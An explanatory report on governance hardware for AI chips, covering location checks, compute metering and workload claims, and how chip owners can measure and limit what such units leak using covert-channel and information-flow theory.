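# Checking That AI Chip Governance Hardware Does Not Leak Secrets

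## What governance hardware on AI chips reports, and to whom

Hardware-enabled governance is a family of proposals for using the chips that train and run AI systems to help show whether their owners are following a rule. The rule might be an export licence that forbids moving the chips to another country, or a treaty that caps the computing a state may use on one AI model. A governance unit, which can be a circuit, a piece of firmware or a separate module, measures an agreed fact about the chip and sends it to someone outside. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, introduced the idea as "on-chip governance mechanisms". Some of the parts already work on commercial chips, but most of the complete mechanisms do not exist yet.

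Interest in governance hardware comes mostly from export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but after a sale its officials rely mostly on documents and occasional visits. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accuse three men with ties to the server builder Super Micro of staging non-working replica servers, with serial-number stickers, in place of machines already in China. Much of the appeal of having the chip do the reporting is that a replica cannot produce a cryptographic signature.

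### Keys, firmware and attestation

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of AI training. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100, and a leading developer may use more than 100,000 of them. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls such a chip, and it runs beneath the server's operating system.

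A chip can prove its identity with a signing key, which is a pair of numbers. The chip keeps the private key secret, and anyone may have the public key. The chip computes a signature from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that signature but cannot forge a new one. On the H100, the manufacturer fuses keys into the silicon. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true or that the chip is still the only holder of the key.

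Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs. Nvidia describes how this works in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centres. A program on the server requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs. The program sends the signed measurements to an Nvidia server, which compares them with reference values Nvidia generated when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. A pass is good evidence that the chip runs the firmware Nvidia released, but it does not show whether that firmware can be trusted.

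### Three things a chip could report

**Location.** GPS works poorly in data centres because attackers can fake the signals and, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the signals often fail to get through the walls. The usual proposal is to measure delay instead. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge over the internet, and the chip signs a reply with its private key. The server checks the signature and times the exchange. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply that arrives a time *t* after the challenge was sent must come from within a distance *tc*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. The cryptography paper *Quantum position verification* gives this as the simplest form of the method.

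If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because light travels about 300 km per millisecond and the signal must go both ways. Internet signals travel at only about two-thirds of that speed, according to a chip-security engineer in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, which would reduce the maximum distance to 1,000 km. With several servers, each distance limit defines a circle around a server, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

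The tighter circle assumes that replies travel no faster than ordinary traffic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that an owner could rent private fibre or a satellite link to speed up replies and make a chip look nearer than it is. No one can beat the bound that uses the full speed of light. An owner can easily delay a reply, but this only widens the circle, and a regulator can treat a chip that might be in a forbidden country as if it were there. That policy causes some false alarms for honest owners.

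The survey *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this method as "relatively low precision". The low precision reduces the risk of leaks, because a server can establish that a chip is not in China without learning which building it is in. The method also does not work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, since a chip without power cannot respond to challenges.

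To report how much computing it has done, a chip needs a meter, which could count clock cycles, arithmetic operations, data moved to memory or energy drawn. The governance unit reads the meter, signs the reading and sends it, and the receiver checks the signature against a public key it obtained beforehand. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already has counters for most of these quantities. But its designers meant them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so he considers them the weakest basis for a meter that must withstand a determined cheat. He classes on-chip metering as a mechanism that still needs research.

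Demand for such counts comes from laws that use computing as a stand-in for capability. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26. Both relied on developers' own figures. A signed count from a single chip would not verify the total for a training run, because a run is spread over thousands of chips and an owner could report accurate counts for only some of them.

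**Claims about a workload.** A workload is whatever job the chips are running. A claim about it might be "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP" (arithmetic operations), an example from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's scheme, the governance unit on each chip records what the chip did. The units then exchange authenticated records, add them up, and sign one statement about the total without giving the exact figure. Other claims could concern the training data or whether a developer ran a particular safety test.

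These claims are the furthest from practice. Ansari cites an assessment that nobody can currently verify workloads in such detail without seeing the customer's code or data. Trusted execution environments might one day remove that need. They are protected areas of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine should not be able to read or change. However, Ansari found that current versions on GPUs do not span the many chips of a large training run.

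A workload claim is the shortest of the three reports, perhaps a single "yes", but to produce it the governance unit needs the most access to what the owner wants to hide. For example, a claim about training data requires access to that data, while a location check requires a key and a clock.

### Where the reporting part sits

The same report can come from three quite different places, and the place matters more for trust than the content does.

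Software that the customer installs is the easiest to examine. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program runs on the server alongside the customer's own software. Nvidia publishes the source code, says the program only reads data and never changes settings, and lets customers save sample output to their own disk to see what it sends. The program reports power, temperature, errors, and the state of the network links. An owner can read all of this data, and one who controls the server could presumably also alter it before it leaves the server, so the GPU has to sign the important measurements.

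Firmware on the chip is harder for the owner to tamper with, because the chip checks the manufacturer's signature before running it. This also makes it harder for the owner to inspect or replace, and manufacturers usually ship it without readable source code. The signal-delay check would mostly run in this firmware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, argues that they need only a software update and bring "no new hardware vulnerabilities". That may well be right about the silicon, but the update still adds a new message that leaves the chip and new code to write it.

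The remaining option is a separate processor beside the accelerator, as in the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee design of Petrie and colleagues. A small separate processor can have a published design, which both sides can study without opening up the accelerator. But in Petrie and colleagues' design, all traffic between the accelerator and the outside world passes through this processor.

### Four parties and two fears

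The host is the state or firm that owns or runs the chips and has secrets to protect. The inspector receives the reports and must be able to believe them. Many papers call the host the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier". The chipmaker designs the accelerator and its firmware and installs the keys. The chipmaker's government can give it orders that the host never sees.

The relationship between these four parties depends on the scheme. Under US export controls, the inspector could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (which enforces them), the exporting company, or an independent auditor, though Avellar and Grunewald note that no system for accrediting such auditors exists. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. Nvidia is acting before any law requires it to. Martin (2026),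 in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported on 30 November that the company will require "neoclouds" (cloud providers that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its tool. The results are meant to support the Bureau's inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A host in Malaysia would therefore have the chipmaker, the inspector and the chipmaker's government all on the opposing side.

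In a treaty between rivals, the inspector could be the one with reason to distrust the chipmaker. A Chinese inspector reading reports from American chips in an American data centre, for example, has to worry that the chipmaker is helping the host. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification.

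The inspector fears that the host will falsify the report. The host could tamper with a meter, or copy the private key out of a chip, load it into a decoy that stays at the approved address, and ship the real chip elsewhere. The host fears that the report will reveal secrets such as model weights, training methods, or the timing of a military project. O'Gara and colleagues add that leaks, or even the fear of them, could push developers to race harder, the opposite of what most governance schemes are meant to achieve. They also cite the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency encryption chip from the 1990s that was designed to let government agencies listen to calls. Public opposition and technical flaws kept it from wide use.

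Most research on governance hardware is about preventing falsified reports. This report is about preventing leaks, which need separate treatment because measures against falsification often make them worse. An encrypted connection between chip and server stops third parties from tampering with reports, but it also stops the host from reading what its own chip sends. Extra meters make cheating harder but add more data to the report. A sealed enclosure stops the host from both tampering with the hardware and inspecting it.

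*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a GPU by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a key, because keys might be extracted with focused ion beams and laser microscopes. Threads on the chip race to increment a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from one GPU to the next. Across 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs, the method picked the right one 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when the test took the better of two runs. That is promising for identification, but each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who made it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of about 2,900 km at the speed of signals in fibre. The reply is also a problem for the host, because it is a long string of noisy numbers from the same processing units that run the workload. If someone hid a few stolen bits in that noise,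 it is hard to see how the host would notice.

### Leaks and commands

Public debate about these chips tends to use "backdoor" for four different things, and evidence against one is rarely evidence against the others. NVIDIA also grouped "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors" together when it denied that its chips contain them.

Open reporting means sending a message whose content, format and schedule the host and inspector have agreed on in advance. A host that thinks the report reveals too much can negotiate the terms before installing anything.

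A side channel is an unintended leak of information through physical or timing effects, such as power draw. The location check could create one because it measures delay precisely. If a busy chip answers a little later than an idle one, the inspector learns something about the host's workload as well as the distance.

A covert channel is a path by which a component deliberately passes on information it is not permitted to share, for instance by choosing among several valid replies according to a secret bit. Reading the report will not expose the channel, because the report looks exactly as it should.

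A remote command goes the other way, from outside into the chip. Examples are the "kill switch" and the operating licence, which lets a chip do a set amount of computing and then slows or stops it until a new licence arrives. Such a command leaks nothing, but it is dangerous because it gives power to whoever holds it, so Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political. The early proposals kept reporting separate from remote control. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats remote lockdown as a possible later step beyond locating the chip.

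*5G CATS* (2026) describes a design in which a chip receives a short lease each time it passes a location check over the mobile network. When the lease runs out, the chip stops computing until it passes another check, so no one has to send a stop signal. A host could confirm that the replies in such a system carry no secrets and still have good reason to refuse it, because its chips would stop if their leases weren't renewed.

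The separation is not perfect, because some incoming messages can change what goes out. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor might have to install a firmware update about every three months, and block the accelerator otherwise. These updates would deliver security fixes, but they could also add new reporting code, so a host that had examined the old firmware would have to examine the new version too.

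## Stating what must not leak, and at what rate

A host can test a claim about what a governance unit leaks if the claim names the secrets, the people who might receive them, and how much secret information could reach those people in a given time. No measurement would settle the claim that the unit "does not spy". Most of the tools for writing testable claims come from computer-security research that began in the 1970s.

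### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The confinement problem is to prevent that program from passing the data to anyone but the customer. In chip governance, the host is the customer and the governance unit is the program. The program's owner is whoever wrote the firmware, or a government with influence over them.

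Lampson observed that a program can harm its customer by doing its job badly, which produces wrong results the customer can complain about, or by leaking information, which usually leaves no sign. A host that waits for evidence of a leak may therefore never find any.

Lampson then sorted the ways out of confinement into three classes. Storage channels are files or memory that the program writes and an outsider reads later. Legitimate channels are messages that the program's owner is entitled to receive, such as the bill for its services. A program can hide data in the bill, and Lampson estimated that a strict format would limit this to "a few bits or tens of bits". Covert channels, in his usage, are things nobody meant as messages, such as the program's effect on the speed of the machine. As long as that effect is not exactly zero, a suitable code will get the data through despite noise,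 if slowly.

The agreed report corresponds to the bill in Lampson's analysis. His remedy was "masking", which means that the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. He pointed out that purchase orders work this way: the vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the sum, and the vendor can refuse the order. A host cannot write its own report, since the inspector would then have no reason to believe it. But if the rules for the report are public, the host can often work out what the report should be and compare that with the actual report. The unit could leak information through any bit the host cannot predict.

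Lampson conceded that full masking could require a lot of resources, and suggested that a customer who can tolerate some leakage limit the channel's capacity instead. Later work developed both options.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) gave the "no leakage" option its standard form, noninterference. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, says roughly that one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second part later sees.

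Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, writes this as a formula. Let *w* be any sequence of inputs to the system that ends with an input from an observer, *Y*. Let *Y*(*w*) be the output that *Y* gets in return, and let *w*/*X* be the same sequence with every input from *X* deleted. Then *X* does not interfere with *Y* if, for every possible *w*,

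*Y*(*w*) = *Y*(*w*/*X*).

In a location check, *X* is the workload and *Y* is the inspector. Deleting the workload's inputs leaves an idle chip, so the formula requires the inspector to get the same replies to the same challenges whether the chip spent the past month training a model or doing nothing. It also rules out delayed leaks, because if a unit stored a secret today and released it next week, next week's reply would depend on today's workload.

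A host can test this by sending identical challenges to a busy chip and an idle one. If even one reply differs because of the workload, the claim is false. Matching replies are weaker evidence, because the formula covers every possible sequence and a rare one might trigger a hidden function. Covering every sequence requires proving a property of the design.

The host also has to decide what counts as output. If the arrival time of a reply does not count, a unit could satisfy the formula and still leak by answering early or late. If replies contain random numbers, as many digital signatures do, they will differ even between two idle chips, so the host has to compare how likely each reply is rather than the replies themselves.

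Noninterference suits a location report, which has no reason to depend on the workload, but it is too strict for a claim about the workload. The claim "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP" would be worthless if it did not depend on the training run. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, gives two everyday examples of the same difficulty. An election has to reveal the tally, which depends on the secret votes, and a password check that rejects a wrong guess reveals that the guess is not the password.

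The natural fix is to let the output depend on the host's secrets only through the agreed answer. If *s* is the host's secrets and *f*(*s*) is the agreed answer, the inspector must see the same output for any two sets of secrets with *f*(*s*₁) = *f*(*s*₂). Two training runs that both fall under the limit then look identical to the inspector, however much they differ in data, method or length. When the agreed answer does not depend on the workload, this condition is the same as ordinary noninterference.

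### Leakage in bits

Real hardware may fall slightly short of even the relaxed condition, so a host needs a way to state by how much. The simplest measure comes from counting outputs.

Suppose the secret, such as an encryption key, is equally likely to be any of *M* values. An observer who guesses once without seeing a report is right with probability 1/*M*. If the report can take *N* forms, the observer has one best guess for each form, so it can guess at most *N* of the *M* values correctly, and its chance of success is at most *N*/*M*. The report therefore multiplies the chance by at most *N*, which is a leak of at most log₂ *N* bits. A yes-or-no report leaks at most one bit, and a report with 1,024 forms leaks at most ten.

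Smith proves that the leak is exactly log₂ *N* when the report involves no randomness, all the secrets are equally likely and each form can occur. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) collects results showing that the leak is at most log₂ *N* even when the report has random parts. This limit holds whatever the observer knew beforehand, and also if the observer wants only part of the secret or gets several guesses. It is useful to a host, which can seldom know what an inspector's intelligence service has already learned.

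*N* must count every form of the report that the receiver can tell apart, including a missing report and the same wording arriving at a different time. If a "yes" or "no" can arrive in any of 1,000 distinguishable milliseconds, those combinations give 2,000 forms, so the report can carry about 11 bits.

Measures of leakage that use averages can badly mislead a host. In an example adapted from Smith, a faulty unit reveals an entire 256-bit key whenever the key's last three bits are zero, and otherwise sends a fixed message. The standard average (Shannon's mutual information) puts this leak at about 32 bits. A second unit always reveals only the last 33 bits, so the average rates it as slightly worse. But the first unit reveals the whole key one time in eight, while the second always leaves 223 bits to guess. Counting the forms a message can take ranks them correctly, at about 253 bits for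 the first unit and 33 for the second.

Leaks also add up over repeated reports. Together, *k* reports that can each take *N* forms leak at most *k* × log₂ *N* bits. The real total may be far lower, and Smith shows that it depends heavily on the question. The questions "is the password *g*?" and "is the secret at most *g*?" each leak at most one bit per answer, but a hundred of the first may rule out only a hundred passwords, while each answer to the second can halve the range of possible values. An inspector who may choose a new computing threshold for every report could therefore find a training run's total computation to one part in a million with 20 questions. A host that agrees to a yes-or-no report should fix the threshold too.

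### The rates the Pentagon tolerated

Once leaks can be measured, someone has to decide how large a leak is acceptable. The US Defense Department tried to do this in the 1980s in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* (1985) uses "covert channel" more broadly than Lampson did, to include data hidden in a permitted message.

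In a typical example, one program was cleared for secret data and another was not. The first sent a 1 by putting a file in a folder, or a 0 by leaving the folder empty. The second read the bit by trying to delete the folder, which works only if it is empty. Gligor calculated that this method could carry about 0.5 bits per second on an IBM personal computer of the time, and that a similar one using a table of open files could carry about 48 bits per second.

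The Orange Book treated a leak rate above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak that fast. It accepted channels below 1 bit per second in most settings. It called for systems to be able to record the use of channels above 0.1 bits per second wherever possible.

These figures are still a handy reference, but they are weakly justified. Gligor, whose guide was written for the Defense Department's National Computer Security Center, says that no specific policy supports the limits of 0.1 and 1. They were a compromise with performance, because closing a channel in a shared computer often slowed everyone's work. That argument is weaker for a governance unit, which might send one short message a day and can send it on a fixed schedule with little loss of performance.

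Gligor instead proposes setting the limit according to the secrets the system holds. In his first example, a system stores up to 10,000 classified satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the rate the Orange Book calls "high", would leak 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, which he considers negligible. In his second example, the system uses 64-bit encryption keys that last for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, which the Orange Book would treat as minor, would leak a key in under 11 minutes. Gligor proposes a limit of 0.002 bits per second for this system, so that leaking a key takes at least as long as the session.

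Even that limit is too high. After seven hours at 0.002 bits per second, an attacker would have about 50 of the 64 bits and could try the remaining combinations, roughly 16,000, almost instantly. The limit has to leave enough of the key unknown that guessing the rest is infeasible. If a modern 256-bit key leaked 128 bits over its whole life, finding the rest would still be far beyond any computer.

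Two of Gligor's rules for measuring channels apply well to chips. An evaluator should calculate a channel's maximum rate assuming no interference from other programs, since an attacker may find a time when there is little. The evaluator should also add the rates of channels that run in parallel. Gligor also notes that a leaking program can encrypt what it sends, so a record of the traffic may show that someone used a channel but generally not what was sent.

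### The smallest secret worth stealing

The same contrast applies to an AI data centre. Suppose the host stores a model whose weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and encrypts them with a 256-bit key. Suppose it also wants to hide whether a large training run has started, which is a single bit.

| Leak rate | 1 TB of weights | 256-bit key | "A large run has started" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | about 2,500 years | 2.6 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
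| 1 bit per second | about 250,000 years | 256 seconds | 1 second |
| 0.1 bits per second | about 2.5 million years | 43 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 1 bit per day | about 22 billion years | 256 days | 1 day |

A rate limit easily protects the weights, because at 1 bit per second they would take far too long to steal through the report. But the encryption key would leak in just over four minutes, and anyone who already had a copy of the encrypted file could then read all of it. Hosts may well guard encrypted files less carefully than the weights themselves, because encryption is supposed to make copying harmless. Training methods fall in between, since a page of about 3,000 characters describing one would leak in less than seven hours.

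No practical rate limit protects a one-bit secret, such as whether a run has started. Slowing the channel only delays the leak, which may help if the secret matters for a week but not if it matters for a year. For secrets this small, the host needs either noninterference or a unit that cannot detect the secret.

The number of bits leaked does not measure how valuable they are. Alvim and colleagues illustrate this with a database of 1,000 users' passwords, each 10 bits long, and a program that reveals one user's password. The 10-bit leak is of little use to an attacker who wants the whole database, since 9,990 bits remain unknown, but it is enough for one who wants to get into any single account. The tolerable rate therefore depends on the smallest valuable secret that the governance unit can reach, and a host can often protect itself better by limiting what the unit can reach than by slowing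 down what it sends.

A limit per chip is not enough either. If every chip in a cluster holds the 256-bit key to the weights, 256 of them could leak the whole key in one round of reports, each leaking a different bit. Large clusters have many times more than 256 chips.

A limit on the long-run rate is also not enough. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) describe a channel that sends 100 bits perfectly in its first instant and only noise from then on. Its capacity is zero because capacity is a long-run average. For short secrets, they propose a "small message criterion" instead, based on how many bits get through, in what time, and how accurately. A governance unit might be most at risk during registration, when a new chip sends its certificates and a longer message than usual would raise no suspicion. A cap on the total number of bits leaked over a period covers such bursts.

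Changing keys gives a unit less time to leak each one. If a unit leaks one bit a day and the host re-encrypts the weights with a new key each month, the unit leaks only about 30 bits of each key, which is useless. This only works if the unit doesn't retain old keys. A unit that kept one could go on leaking it for the rest of the year, and whoever received the whole key could decrypt any copy of the weights encrypted with it. Lampson's first requirement for a confined program was that it keep no memory between calls, and a host that relies on changing keys needs its governance units to meet the same requirement.

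### A template for the claim

A testable claim must specify the sender, the receiver, the secrets it covers, how much may leak, over what period, and under what assumptions. The entries below are invented examples for two hosts, a cloud company and a state, each with 4,000 chips and a daily location report. Only the state minds if outsiders learn that its chips are busy.

| Part of the claim | Cloud company protecting customers' models | State hiding the timing of its projects |
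|---|---|---|
| Sender | All 4,000 governance units, counted together | The same |
| Receiver | The inspector, the chipmaker and anyone watching the outgoing links | The same |
| Secrets | The 256-bit keys that encrypt the weights | Whether a large training run is under way |
| Limit, beyond the agreed report | 64 bits in total per key | Zero: busy and idle chips send the same messages at the same times |
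| Period | The 90-day life of each key | As long as the chips are installed |
| Assumptions | Units keep no old keys; the host records every outgoing message | Units have no way out except the links the host records |

A sceptic can challenge each entry. They could find a radio in the unit, which would violate an assumption, or show that replies from busy chips arrive a microsecond late, which would violate the state's limit. The same hardware might satisfy the first claim but not the second.

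The cloud company's limit of 64 bits is strict in practice, even though it leaves 192 bits of each key unknown. If 4,000 chips report daily for 90 days, they send 360,000 reports, and a single unpredictable bit in each would total more than 5,000 times the limit. The company therefore has to be able to account for practically every bit that its governance units send.

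## Choosing what the report may contain

A host can account for every bit its governance units send and still leak a secret, because the agreed report may contain it. Before looking for covert channels, the host has to work out what each permitted field would reveal to someone who can compare it with a large collection of recordings.

### What telemetry reveals about a workload

Telemetry is a chip's running record of its own condition, such as its power draw, temperature and how busy its memory is. Inspectors would like it because it can expose hidden training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine standard counters on Nvidia GPUs once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models and trained a classifier to tell training from everything else. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, and it did almost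 as well with five seconds of data as with thirty.

They call these readings "content-agnostic" and "privacy-preserving" because the counters never access model weights, training data or code. A cloud company might accept that level of privacy, but a state that wants to hide when it trains its models could not, because the classifier detects when training happens.

The same readings can also help identify the model. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, used only power and temperature, which any user of the GPU could read without special privileges. They ran transformers (the type of model behind today's chatbots) on an Nvidia A40 for 120 seconds at a time, took about seven readings a second, and trained a neural network on the results. The network identified a published language model's family correctly 89% of the time on average. Within one family, it distinguished four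 versions by their number of attention heads, the parallel units that relate words to each other, without a mistake. Running other programs on the same GPU made little difference to the results.

The risk to a host is smaller than those figures suggest. The network chose among eight language models in four families, all of which it had already seen, and the four versions it separated so cleanly differ greatly in size. This shows that an observer can recognise a known design, which is easier than working out an unknown one. When the team told Nvidia, the company replied that users should disable telemetry for more security-sensitive work, which a host could hardly do under a treaty that required telemetry.

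Memory traffic may be even more sensitive. *PAGE404* (2026) reports identifying which program a victim was running with nearly 94% accuracy from the movement of memory pages. *NVBleed* (2025) describes a similar attack that uses only timing on the links between GPUs. The attack identified 18 applications, ten of them deep-learning models, with F1 scores (which penalise both misses and false matches) above 82% on one system and 96% on another.

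Some language models send each piece of text to a few of many specialised sub-networks called experts. *MoEcho* (2025) shows that a GPU's performance counters reveal how heavily each expert is used. The choice of experts depends on the text, so this also puts users' privacy at risk. These were attacks by outsiders, but a report with detailed memory or counter data could give an inspector much the same information.

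Sampling a chip's power draw less often does little to hide what kind of work it is doing until the samples are very far apart. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million samples a second. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Keeping only one sample in 256 barely changed the result. Training stands out mainly because the chip's power draw dips regularly, when it stops to update the model's weights.

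None of these experiments tested power averaged over a day. A daily average would blur out the pattern within each training step, so it probably wouldn't reveal the model's design. But it would still show that a cluster had gone from half power to full power and stayed there for six weeks.

### What a location check reveals besides the country

The delay check described earlier gives a chip's maximum distance from a server, which reveals more when the server is closer. Petrie and colleagues expect the check to typically locate a chip to within a country, but very precisely if the server is nearby. A reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 km of the server, while a reply after 0.2 milliseconds places it within 30 km, which may be enough to identify the city. Combining measurements from several servers narrows the area further.

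Measures against cheating tend to reveal chip locations more precisely. Avellar and Grunewald list two: dense networks of servers near countries with a high risk of smuggling, and a central registry that ties each chip to a specific location. Dense networks would locate honest owners in Malaysia more precisely than owners in France. With the registry, the inspector already has each chip's address, so the imprecision of the delay check does not hide it from the inspector.

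The replies also show which chips are online. A chip without power cannot reply, so an inspector who polls every chip hourly learns when a new cluster starts up and how many chips it has. Chips that stop replying at the same moment probably share a building or a power supply, which would let the inspector work out the size of each site. If the state in the previous section started up 4,000 new chips, their first replies might reveal the project timing it wants to hide. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that hardware monitoring could be used to surveil legitimate users.

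Petrie and colleagues suggest two ways to blur the location. In the simpler one, the chip delays its replies until the measurement only just confirms that it is in the permitted region. Suppose a server stands in the middle of a permitted region that extends 1,500 km in every direction. A chip that replies in 2 milliseconds reveals that it is within 300 km of the server. If it replies after 10 milliseconds instead, the inspector still has proof that it is in the region but learns little else.

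Alternatively, the chip can time the exchange itself, without telling the server which chip it is, and then sign a statement such as "this device is in an allowable area". The inspector sees no distances, but has to trust the chip's clock and firmware as well as its key, whereas in the ordinary check the only clock that matters is the server's.

### Ways to send less

The host can cut down the report in several ways, most of which can be combined. The table shows the most data each kind of report could carry in a year if a faulty or malicious unit chose every bit. The right-hand column is for the 4,000 chips in the earlier example.

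| Report | Bits a year, one chip | Bits a year, 4,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| A 64-bit counter every minute | 33.6 million | 135 billion |
| A 64-bit counter every day | 23,360 | 93 million |
| One of 16 levels every day | 1,460 | 5.8 million |
| A yes or no every month | 12 | 48,000 |
| A yes or no every month for the whole fleet | | 12 |

The first figure is 64 bits times the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about four megabytes, which is enough for more than 131,000 encryption keys of 256 bits. A counter that works as intended would carry far less information because its next value is largely predictable, but the host cannot predict the last few digits, so a malicious unit could use them to leak data. The 12 bits in the fourth row assume that the answer always arrives on time. If an answer could also go missing, each month would have three possible outcomes and the limit would rise to 19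 bits.

Lengthening the reporting period reduces the total number of bits the most, because it removes whole reports. Reporting every day instead of every minute cuts the total by a factor of 1,440, while reporting one of 16 levels instead of a full counter cuts it by a factor of 16.

Rounding protects the host only if reports are also infrequent. Suppose a chip reports a cluster's running total every minute, rounded down to the nearest multiple of 10^24 operations. The figure stays at 3 × 10^24 for days, then changes to 4 × 10^24. In that minute the inspector knows the total almost exactly, and the time until the next change reveals the speed of the run.

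Reporting only whether a value exceeds the rule's threshold reveals less than reporting a rounded value. This works well when the rule is itself a threshold, such as 10^25 operations, and less well when the inspector needs to watch a trend.

A large number of chips can stay under a tight limit only if the report gives totals for the whole fleet. The cloud company in the previous section allowed 64 bits per 90-day key. One bit a month from each of its 4,000 chips would use 12,000 bits in that time, while one bit a month for the whole fleet would use three. The inspector has to trust whatever adds up the records. In Petrie and colleagues' design, the governance units do this among themselves, so the records of individual chips, called "receipts", need never leave the host's network.

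A fleet total also hides which site did the work, as long as the total always covers the same chips. If an inspector can request the total for 4,000 chips and then for the first 3,999, the difference is the exact figure for the last chip.

### How repeated questions rebuild a value

The subtraction trick is one example of how leaks add up over repeated reports. Yes-or-no answers have the same weakness. Suppose a training run used 6.3 × 10^25 operations, and the inspector knows only that the figure is below 16 × 10^25. The inspector may ask yes-or-no questions, choosing each one after hearing the last answer.

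1. Below 8 × 10^25? Yes.
2. Below 4 × 10^25? No.
3. Below 6 × 10^25? No.
4. Below 7 × 10^25? Yes.

After four answers, the inspector knows that the total lies between 6 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25. Ten more questions would narrow the range to a width of about 10^22, less than a five-thousandth of the total.

The answers can leak more information if the inspector chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. If the two sides fix 15 thresholds in advance, only 16 combinations of answers are possible, because a total below one threshold is also below all the higher ones. The answers therefore reveal at most four bits. If the inspector may instead choose 15 thresholds one after another, there are 32,768 possible outcomes, which can reveal up to 15 bits. So a host can allow quite a long list of questions if the list is fixed in advance.

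Two inspectors who may each ask only one question can also pool their answers. If one regulator asks whether a training run used more than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and another asks about 10^26, together they can place the run in one of three bands. A host should therefore keep a single count of the questions anyone may ask about the same quantity.

The same search can locate a chip. An inspector who may redraw the "allowable area" before each check could ask about Malaysia, then its western half, then the northern half of that, and so on. Malaysia covers about 330,000 square kilometres, so 15 halvings would narrow the search to about 10 square kilometres. In practice, unless a server were close by, the search would stop much earlier because the delay measurement is imprecise.

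### Fingerprints now, data later

A one-word answer leaves the inspector with nothing to check if suspicions arise later. One solution is to give the inspector a fingerprint of the detailed records now and the right to demand some of the records afterwards.

The fingerprint comes from a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string, usually of 256 bits. Changing one character of the file produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. Once a host has handed over the fingerprint of its training log, an inspector who later sees the log can detect any change to it. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Petrie and colleagues propose putting hashes of the training data into the receipts, so that a developer can later show an auditor which data it used.

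A plain hash hides only what nobody can guess. Suppose the host commits to the number of chips in a training run, which is somewhere between 1 and 100,000. An inspector can hash all 100,000 possible numbers on a laptop in under a second and see which one matches. The remedy is to add a long random number, called a salt. If *m* is the record, *r* the salt and *H* the hash function, the host sends

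*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*).

To test a guess for *m*, the inspector would now also have to guess *r*, which is infeasible with a 256-bit salt. When the inspector demands the record, the host hands over *r* and *m*, and the inspector recomputes *c*. Each record needs a fresh salt, because if the host reused one, the inspector could tell from two equal fingerprints that nothing had changed between reports.

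The host should choose the salts, because it can then compute each fingerprint and confirm that the governance unit sent exactly that string. Since the host can predict all 256 bits, the fingerprint doesn't count against its leakage allowance. If the unit chose the salts, it could try different ones until a fingerprint began with bits of a stolen key. Letting the host choose doesn't weaken the inspector's check, because the host still cannot find a second record with the same fingerprint.

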